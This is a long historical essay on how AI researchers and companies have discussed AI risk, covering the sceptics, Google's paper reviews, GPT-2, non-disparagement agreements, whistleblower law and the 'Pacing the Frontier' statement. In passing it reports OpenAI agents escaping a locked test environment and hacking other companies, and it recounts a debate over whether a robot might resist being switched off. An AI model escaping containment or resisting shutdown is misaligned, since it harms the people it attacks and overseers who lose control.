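Russell thought the problem was worse than a badly designed survey. *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes him as writing that "a kind of denialism is emerging" among AI researchers, and that some even denied their field could achieve its long-term goals. He compared them to a bus driver who steers all of humanity towards a cliff and promises that the bus will run out of petrol first. This is a fair complaint about anyone who seeks money to build human-level AI and then reassures the public that it is impossible, but it applies less well to the many researchers who were working on narrow tasks such as translation and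 had never promised more.

The sceptics' simplest technical objection was that nobody could see a path from the programs of the day to human-level intelligence. Yampolskiy concedes that this may be true, but replies that researchers would need all the time available to develop safety measures.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, argued instead that evolution had given humans the desire to control resources and other people, and that engineers had no reason to build it into machines. Some opponents believed that such desires would arise anyway, so that a robot told to fetch coffee might resist being switched off, like the factory program with Samuel's subsidiary intentions. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build such a robot and extremely stupid to leave out the obvious safeguards.

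This reply works if the necessary safeguards are obvious. An engineer can easily tell the robot not to knock anyone over, but it is much harder to list everything that a very capable machine must not do, which was Wiener's worry about stating a purpose badly. Yampolskiy cites research suggesting that such drives would emerge for economic and game-theoretic reasons, but nobody in those years could test this on a machine clever enough to resist being switched off.

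Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objected that doomsday stories require a long chain of events, any of which might not happen. Such a chain can make a disaster unlikely. If a disaster needs five events, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has occurred, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But the number of events depends on how someone divides up the story, and there may be several routes to a similar disaster. A 3% chance of human extinction would also be far too high to ignore.

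The two camps were closer on practical matters than all this suggests. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, May 2015) summarised a review by the writer Scott Alexander of leading researchers' statements. Alexander found that both the sceptics and the worried researchers wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, without panic or bans. Krakovna was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and had reason to welcome this result, and "a few bright people" could mean very different budgets to different readers. Even so, much of the disagreement was about how researchers should talk about the subject in public.

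### The case for silence

Some researchers preferred not to discuss the subject in public. *AI Risk Skepticism* records their reasoning under the heading "Keep it Quiet". They thought that talk of AI's risks might endanger research funding and bring government regulation, and that discussing the risks and advanced AI's possible capabilities in public could help cause another AI winter. Yampolskiy adds that senior researchers contacted him and a colleague when the two wrote about people who might build harmful AI on purpose. The researchers were worried about how the publication might affect AI's development and funding. He does not name them or say how many there were, but his account is more direct evidence of the fear than anything in the AAAI report.

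The claim that warnings reduce funding does not fit the recent history well. The earlier cuts that followed the Lighthill report came from disappointment, not fear. Joy published his warning in 2000, when the American nanotechnology programme was just starting, and by 2004 federal agencies were spending nearly $1 billion a year on nanotechnology. At about the time celebrities were warning about AI, Selman described commercial interest in it as "at a scale never seen before in our field." Both fields grew rapidly while receiving many warnings, but the warnings may still have affected funding. Spending might have grown even faster without them, or reassurance from people such as Smalley might have limited the damage.

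Regulation is a more realistic worry. Fear of human cloning led many governments to ban it, and the biologists at Asilomar accepted restrictions on their own experiments. But AI researchers should welcome regulation that prevents a real disaster, so fear of regulation justifies silence only if the danger is small or the rules would be bad. Researchers who keep quiet about a risk to avoid rules have usually already decided that it isn't serious, and they have prevented others from checking. Silence might also lead to stricter rules later. As Drexler told Smalley, false reassurance would eventually fail and expose scientists to a destructive backlash.

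Warnings, like promises, imply that very capable machines are coming, and funders may feel that scientists misled them if the machines do not arrive. This is a more plausible link between warnings and an AI winter than the idea that warnings will frighten funders away. It is a good reason not to exaggerate how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it applies just as much to a researcher who promises a government intelligent machines in ten years and doesn't mention danger.

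Finally, by 2009 the strategy could no longer keep the public from hearing about superintelligence. If AI researchers said nothing, people would still hear about it from others who knew less about AI. Horvitz and Selman mentioned a growing interest among non-experts in radical outcomes and gave the example of *The Singularity Is Near*, a book and forthcoming film. By 2015 some of the most famous people in science and business were discussing the subject.

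### Baum's hints

In 2018 Seth Baum, who distinguished intellectual from politicised scepticism, looked for evidence on whether academics played down superintelligence to protect their field. He thought the AI winters had made many researchers averse to talk of superintelligence. He quoted the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who had dismissed beliefs about superintelligence that year and urged people not to fear AI but to marvel at the skill of the specialists creating it. Baum took this to suggest that some scepticism may serve to protect the field.

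Bentley reassured the public and praised his profession, but his remark does not show why he did so. Someone who sincerely thought superintelligence was a fantasy could have written the same words. Baum's historical evidence shows that researchers had a motive, but to show that they acted on it he would have needed private letters, interviews or statements that changed with the audience.

Baum wrote that there were "at least some hints" of politicised scepticism, but he did not claim to have found any, and he said nobody knew how much of it there was. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, as the tobacco companies had, and most of the debate was civil. He noted one lapse by Etzioni, whose article about the survey included a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, for which Etzioni then apologised. Baum added that the motive had weakened, because researchers in a boom built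 on real achievements had little reason to fear for their jobs. He thought it might persist among those old enough to remember an earlier bust.

Baum found similar hints in companies. Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had both expressed doubts about superintelligence, and they ran businesses that regulation could hurt. Yet a survey of 45 projects that aimed to build AI as versatile as a person found only two that dismissed concerns about risk. Baum also anticipated that a company might instead express concern in order to look responsible and escape regulation, much as polluting firms advertise concern for the environment.

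### GPT-2

OpenAI faced a similar suspicion the following year. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that had learned from millions of web pages to continue text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In one sample, it wrote a fluent news story about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The largest version had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers that a program adjusts as it learns. Researchers at the time commonly published such programs in full, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version. It said that people might use the largest one to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam.

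Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. She had a point about reproduction, because outsiders could not measure the full model's dangers without access to it. OpenAI had also shown the work to some journalists before the announcement, and newspapers reported that it had built an AI too dangerous to release. If OpenAI had only wanted to keep the model out of the wrong hands, it could have said nothing about it.

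But OpenAI also said it wanted researchers to discuss when they should withhold their work, and it could not start that discussion in secret. The press coverage therefore does not show whether OpenAI wanted attention for its warning or for itself. Its later conduct is slightly better evidence. It released larger versions of the model in May and August, worked with outside researchers who studied possible misuse, and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. A cautious laboratory would behave this way, but one that had enjoyed the attention could easily have followed the same schedule.

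The quiet months also did not show that the original fear was exaggerated, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or few criminals may have wanted the program. In August 2019 two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. After that, OpenAI could no longer keep such a program from anyone by withholding its own.

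## Employers and what their researchers may say, 2020 to 2026

By 2020 large technology companies employed many of the people who studied AI's harms, and some of them studied their employer's own products. An employer can stop a paper, change its wording or dismiss the person who wrote it, while the senior researchers who worried about Yampolskiy's writing could only tell him so.

A company has good reasons to read its researchers' papers before they are published. A paper may reveal trade secrets or customers' data, or it may be wrong. The company also has a reason to prefer papers that make its products look good. One reviewer can act on all these reasons in a single set of comments, so outsiders can learn very little just from knowing that a company changed a paper.

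### Google's "sensitive topics"

Google added a step to its review of research papers in June 2020, according to three of its employees. Reuters described the policy that December in a report that Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Google now also asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects, including software that analyses faces or feelings, or that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. Its dozens of sensitive topics also included China, Israel, religion, Covid-19, insurance, the oil industry and self-driving vehicles. Two others, bias in Google's services and systems that recommend content (such as YouTube's video suggestions), were close to the company's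 own business.

Such a list can be defended, because a study that sorts faces by race may harm people who never agreed to take part, and a lawyer may notice a privacy problem that an engineer has missed. But public relations staff know little about such harms or about privacy. Their job is to protect the company's reputation, and Google evidently wanted them to consider how a study would look.

The clearest example is a paper on recommendation systems. Shortly before its publication, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges". One of the researchers later reported that they had removed all references to Google products. A draft that Reuters saw had mentioned YouTube and raised concerns that recommendation systems can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair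 results", offer too little diversity of content and lead to political polarization. The published version stated instead that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

Both versions may be true, since engineers can adjust a system that spreads false information so that it spreads accurate information instead. But the published sentence is selective, because it describes what a good system could do and leaves out what a bad one does. The manager's second instruction did not prevent this. Some of the challenge remained in the paper's title, which refers to aligning these systems with human values and so implies that they are not already aligned. The published paper also did not credit Google's researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

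Reuters found at least two other papers that Google's reviewers had softened. In one, according to a single source, the authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. In the published version, they still write in one place that they used Google Translate and in another that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so a careful reader could infer that Google Translate had made the mistakes.

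The other paper concerned *large language models*, programs like GPT-2 that learn from enormous quantities of text. Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors showed that these models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted passages from that text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The review took more than 100 emails, and the authors removed a discussion of the legal risks. BusinessLIVE reported in *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) that Carlini complained to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. He wrote that the lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", delete references to Google technology, and drop the words "breach" and "sensitive". Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had edited the paper thoroughly because the authors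 had used some legal terms inaccurately.

Google's explanation fits some of these edits better than others. "Breach" has a legal meaning, and "risks" is arguably more exact than "dangers" because it covers harms that may never happen. But "concerns" is not a legal term, and changing it to "considerations" removes the authors' opinion without correcting any fact. The list of edits comes from Carlini, who was angry, and Google gave only a general defence. Google still published the paper's main finding, that language models can leak personal data.

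### Timnit Gebru's paper

The best-known dispute over a Google paper began in autumn 2020. Timnit Gebru, who led the company's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, had written a paper on the dangers of large language models with several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Google's search engine already relied on one of these models. Bender shared a draft with MIT Technology Review, which described it in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Gebru and her co-authors warned that training the models uses a great deal of energy and money, and that the training text is too vast for anyone to check for racist or abusive language. They also argued that the models draw effort away from research that might achieve real understanding, and that their fluent text can easily fool people.

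Gebru and Google gave different accounts of the review, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces emails from both sides. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it and sent it to more than 30 researchers. By her account, the staff only asked her for updates for two months. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper by the following week. The objections, she wrote, were in a "privileged and confidential" document. Her manager could read it aloud to her, but she was not allowed to know who wrote it.

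Jeff Dean, who headed Google's AI research, replied that the company required two weeks to review a paper, but that Gebru and her co-authors had shared this one a day before the conference's deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she would leave unless she was told everyone he had consulted and exactly what they had said. According to Dean, Google accepted her resignation.

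The two accounts of the departure partly agree. Data Center Dynamics reports Gebru's statement that she had offered to resign after a suitable interval if Google would not discuss the paper further. Google ended her employment at once, partly because of an email she had sent to colleagues. Its message called the email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020).

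Dean's objections to the paper are harder to accept as a full explanation. The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that it did mention attempts to make models smaller and to measure their bias, although the authors considered these inadequate. Dean may have had other studies in mind, but authors can quickly add a missing study. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review.

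Dean later made a stronger complaint, that the paper used environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". The draft drew on a 2019 study that estimated emissions of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one elaborate training method, and about two-thirds of a tonne for BERT, Google's own model. Dean presumably meant the first figure. Gebru defended the citation, pointing out that many other institutions had cited the same study. If Dean was right, any honest reviewer would have insisted on a correction, but correcting one figure, even a seriously wrong one, did not require withdrawing the paper, as Google had ordered the authors to do.

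Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review. The conference accepted it. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, for moving files outside the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity. One Canadian academic turned down a $60,000 grant from Google in protest. Dean admitted that the review was confusing, and managers told staff that they would clarify it and that most papers would not need extra vetting. Zoubin Ghahramani, the research director responsible for rewriting the rules, said of self-critical research, "We need to be comfortable with that discomfort".

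### Telling review from control of tone

A reviewer protecting a secret can tell the authors what it is, and a reviewer checking accuracy can point to a false or unsupported statement. If the only complaint is that a sentence sounds negative, the reviewer is controlling tone. The remedy should also fit the complaint. A wrong figure should be corrected, so an order to withdraw the whole paper over one suggests that the reviewer objects to something else.

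Authors should be able to answer criticism of their papers. Academic referees are usually anonymous, so Google's refusal to name its reviewers doesn't suggest bad intent. But academic authors receive referees' comments in writing and can reply or revise. Gebru said that she had to listen to the objections rather than read them, and that Google ignored her written answer.

The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose a company changes ten of its researchers' claims about harm and softens every one. If honest corrections were equally likely to soften or strengthen a claim, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). But authors may tend to overstate harm. If 80% of honest corrections would soften a claim, ten in a row would happen about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). One-sided changes are therefore suspicious only if the original claims did not already tend to overstate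 harm, which somebody has to check.

Outsiders can rarely see the drafts, but some signs of company review appear in the published paper. It may describe a whole class of product without naming the one the company sells, or leave the company's researchers off the list of authors. Readers can also check whether the company ever publishes results that could drive customers away. In 2021 some founding editors of a journal of AI ethics proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. A company could do this without revealing any secrets, and readers would know when a lawyer had reviewed the text.

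### The price of speaking freely

None of these signs would reveal a researcher who softened his own words before anybody asked. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, left Google. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly. His explanation does not imply that anyone had censored him. An employee who likes his employer may hold back out of loyalty, and outsiders then hear his full opinion only after he leaves.

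In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticise the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

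Confidentiality agreements protect secrets, and defamation law already protects companies against damaging falsehoods. A non-disparagement agreement adds a ban on criticism that is true and reveals no secrets, so it cannot be justified as a check on accuracy. It also distorts what the public hears. If six of the ten researchers who leave a laboratory are worried, and five of those six sign, the public hears from one worried person and may assume the other nine were content.

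Kokotajlo's willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad secrecy terms kept them from speaking publicly about the dangers they saw. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they also asked for protection from retaliation. According to The Verge Today, they thought existing law was insufficient because it protected people who reported illegal activity, and most of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

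The companies fairly objected that an employee can be sincerely mistaken, and that a broad right to disclose could expose security details that help a thief or a rival. Those risks are a reason to decide carefully who should hear a warning, perhaps a regulator before a newspaper, but they don't justify making a company the only judge of warnings about itself.

### OpenAI's economists

In 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on AI's harm to the economy, such as how many jobs it might replace. The report, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, relied on four anonymous sources, who said the change had helped lead at least two members of the economic research team to leave. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September and later joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models,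 according to Gizmodo. In a parting message, he reportedly described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

Later accounts made this sound worse. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, a summary of another outlet's story, changes "advocacy arm" to "propaganda arm" and omits the tension. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED, so the public knows his message only through people who had seen it.

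OpenAI replied partly in an internal memo by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. He wrote that the company should "build solutions" and not only publish research on "hard subjects", because it was responsible for what its technology did. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the company also said it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its research.

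Kwon's position is partly reasonable, since a company that causes unemployment should help to address it. But researchers can report a problem without being able to solve it. If they have to wait until they can offer a solution, they will delay longest the findings on problems nobody knows how to solve, which governments need early. His wording still allowed bad news to be published. To show that OpenAI was controlling tone, a critic would need a finished study that it had refused to publish and the reasons it gave the researchers.

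A company can also affect research by reorganising its teams, without editing any drafts. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and moved the staff to other teams. The team's work had included economic research. Companies reorganise for many reasons, so this is one of the hardest forms of influence for an outsider to judge.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

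By the summer of 2026, some employers were supporting their employees' warnings. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on launch day, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

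*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a statement in which the workers said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the statement.

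The increase from 13 signatories on the Right to Warn letter to more than 1,100 on this one does not show how much freer researchers had become. The hacking had alarmed many people, the request was mild, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could sign knowing that their employers agreed. Earlier in the year, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had taken a position less comfortable for their managers. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they urged both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

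Even with this support, 267 of the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared a manager, and others harassment online or questions from a future employer. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures as a share of each company's staff on LinkedIn, which was 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind together. The difference could come from what employees believe, how safe they feel or who asked them to sign, and the staff totals include many people who do no research.

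The signatories also kept their own tone restrained. The statement opens with the claim that AI could create "a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called this soft-pedalling. He thought most readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. thezvi, who supported the statement, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as necessary to get so many signatures.

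Like the robot laboratory, the organisers had to choose between saying everything they believed and keeping the audience they wanted. Individual employees could be blunter. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in his own comment.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had left Anthropic. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If so, these companies have publicly understated their leaders' fears, even though critics accuse them of exaggerating the danger.

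Coxon's evidence is what he heard from colleagues, which outsiders cannot check. However, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human intentions, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His reply makes Coxon's account of private fear among his colleagues easier to believe. It also shows that at least one senior employee thought he could express that fear in public and keep his job.

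Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of silencing him. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says he found its safety efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI with greater than human abilities unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together. Better rules on what employees may say would not have addressed this concern, though they might let more people voice it without resigning.

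### Whistleblower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives some of these employees legal protection. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains how it works. Developers of the largest models may not retaliate against "covered employees" who report critical risks. The developers must also tell these employees about their rights and provide an anonymous way to report a danger. If an employee shows that retaliation was probably a factor in a dismissal, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons.

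This shift in the burden of proof could matter a great deal. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. As in Gruendel's case against Figure, outsiders cannot tell which account is true, and the company holds most of the documents.

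But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the Act protects. It covers those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably doesn't cover an economist who finds that AI will destroy jobs or a researcher who studies racist language in training data, so Cunningham and Gebru would have gained little from it.

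Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public, as well as those who report a breach of federal law. That would partly meet the objection in the Right to Warn letter. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that Grassley tried to hurry the bill through the Senate in late September and that it was still pending in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party's promises to investigate AI companies. If the old Congress does not pass the bill before the new one meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

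## Warnings that attract money and warnings that cost it, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that the world should take the danger of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about AI's most severe risks. Some of their colleagues thought voicing them had become too easy. IBM's sales executives, in McCorduck's account, had feared that a frightening machine would not sell, but critics now accused AI companies and campaigners of profiting from fear of AI.

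### Who gains from a warning

The next day, Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning, told VentureBeat that groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety get their funding by convincing donors that the existential risk from AI is real. He did not question their sincerity. He pointed out that researchers like him get their money by convincing agencies and companies that better software will help science, medicine, the economy and national defence.

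AI safety groups, like any charity devoted to one danger, depend on donors who fear it. A fire-prevention charity does too, and fires are real. Donations don't explain why the founders became worried, because donors look for people who already share their worry. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names two wealthy technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, as key funders of the early safety groups. Money matters more once a group has staff to pay. If the group came to think the danger was small, it would have to tell its donors and perhaps close. Its continued warnings are therefore weak evidence that it has reconsidered the question.

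Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, gave a longer list of motives for spreading it in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of The Batch. He wrote that large companies can use fear to win regulations that burden their competitors, including those that let anyone download their models. Entrepreneurs can impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Fear also brings cheap publicity and lets a company present its own product as the safe one. If it leads to new laws, businesses that help AI developers comply with them can gain customers. Ng thought that one prominent supporter of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, had this conflict of interest.

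Ng also described how someone might become alarmist without planning to. A researcher makes a mild remark about danger, receives attention and praise, and makes a stronger remark next time. Eventually she feels obliged to be consistent with her earlier remarks. This seems more realistic than a plot, but the same thing could happen to a researcher who becomes known for reassuring people.

Ng ended by admitting that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and said he would rather argue about a policy's effects. He declared his strong support for open-source AI, which the regulations he opposed could have restricted.

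Another version of the charge concerns critics who have nothing to sell. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science and technology studies, coined the word *criti-hype*. Horning's *The postman always rings twice* explains that it describes critics who take technology companies' extravagant claims at face value and so end up advertising the product. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its advertising is extraordinarily good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Mark Zuckerberg owns a "mind-control ray" believes Meta's claim and objects only to its consequences.

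Vinsel's term "criti-hype" fits a critic who relies on the seller's word, but not one who has tested the product, even if her conclusion pleases the seller. Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors, for example, extracted personal data from language models to show that the models can reproduce it. Warnings about superintelligence are harder to classify because nobody can test it. A critic who accepts a chief executive's prediction that it is coming is guilty of criti-hype unless she has reasons of her own.

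TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* makes a more careful accusation. It accepts that the people who warn about AI may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but argues that companies with plenty to gain helped make them prominent. If companies invite only the most alarmed researchers to speak, the audience gets a distorted idea of what researchers think, even if every speaker is sincere.

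### Do sellers of AI spread fear?

Most sellers of AI did not try to frighten people about it, and more of them probably would have if fear were a good way to sell it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AI as versatile as a person. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Zuckerberg had called fears of a takeover more hysterical than valid. The chief executives who spoke of extinction mostly ran younger companies that specialised in AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

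A defender of the charge could answer that a young company needs attention more than Microsoft does. Altman's record fits this answer. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a famous product and regulators to deal with, he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct. Perhaps he gave up the warnings when they stopped being useful, or he may have become less afraid as he watched the technology work. His public remarks fit either explanation.

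Greed is an unlikely motive for most people who warn about AI, because anyone with the skills to work on either safety or AI development could expect to earn more in development. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor in the field, gave roughly $50 million for work on AI safety. Private investors put nearly $100 billion into AI companies that year, about 2,000 times as much. Other donors, governments and the companies themselves also paid for safety work, but not enough to close the gap. A press report quoted on the personal website fromjason.xyz says that certain nonprofits concerned about extinction each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI raised $20 billion in a single round.

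But these totals do not rule out a smaller financial incentive, since a philosopher or campaigner who could never have worked at xAI may owe her whole career to Open Philanthropy. Small sums can also crowd out other work if the two compete for something scarcer than money. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told VentureBeat that the people most vocal about existential risk were already among the best-resourced, and that their influence could shape what governments, companies and philanthropists paid for. Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit Cohere for AI, worried that their warnings took resources from research on models already in use.

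Hooker also gave evidence that warnings do not advance a scientific career. At a leading machine-learning conference that May, she said, existential risk was a fringe topic, and the few researchers who discussed it felt marginalised. A warning that attracted a donor could therefore also annoy colleagues. *Facing ai extinction* (2023), a researcher's article in New Scientist, discusses why experts were not worried about extinction. The researcher had once assumed that they must have good reasons, but concluded after ten years in the field that the main reasons were cultural and historical, including the memory of several failed cycles of hype.

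Hinton gave up his job at Google to warn about AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares to do the same. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs after warning about harms that had nothing to do with extinction. Meredith Whittaker, who left Google in 2019 after a dispute and later became president of the Signal Foundation, complained that Hinton had not really supported them when they were taking real risks. Her remark suggests that what people risk by giving a warning depends on its subject. Gebru had criticised a kind of program that her employer was already using, whereas a researcher can warn about superintelligence without criticising any product on sale.

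Warnings about AI are much older than the AI industry. Alan Turing cautioned that people should expect machines to take control, and Norbert Wiener drafted his warning in 1949. People can therefore reach this conclusion without a financial reason, but that does not explain why any particular executive repeats it today.

### The complaint that advocates are too mild

Outsiders accused the safety community of exaggerating the risks of AI, but some of its own members accused it of understating them. In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, published the essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They had talked to many people about stopping the development of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as a person. They wrote that too many of these people thought stopping would be best but that no government would agree to it. These people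 believed that anyone who asked for a stop would lose the influence needed to win smaller measures, so they asked only for the smaller measures and kept quiet about wanting a stop, taking care to say nothing literally untrue.

Leahy and Alfour called this lying for personal gain. They argued that hiding a belief is a lie if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the speaker intends. Their main example was the *responsible scaling policy*, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They wrote that many safety researchers endorsed these policies much more loudly than their private view that all progress towards AGI should stop. One group that promoted the policies described them as a "pragmatic middle ground". People outside the community then told Leahy and Alfour that only a minority wanted to stop, and this belief made it harder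 for anybody else to ask for a stop.

The most popular comment on the essay used the example of a minimum wage. Suppose an economist would like it to be $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because she thinks $15 can pass. She is dishonest only if she pretends, when the subject comes up, that she doesn't want $20. Similarly, a researcher can believe both that a wiser world would stop building AGI and that scaling policies are the best measure available in this one. The commenter also called "lie" a loaded word for an omission and said "mislead" would have been fairer.

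The commenter is right about the word. A researcher who praises scaling policies but omits her wish to stop development has made a selective statement, in the terms used for the invented robot laboratory, and it becomes misleading when a politician reasonably concludes that she thinks development is safe enough to continue. The minimum wage is an easier case because everyone knows that campaigners bargain, so a legislator who hears a demand for $15 will suspect that the speaker would accept more. But a legislator who hears a scientist recommend annual safety reports is unlikely to guess that she fears AI could kill him.

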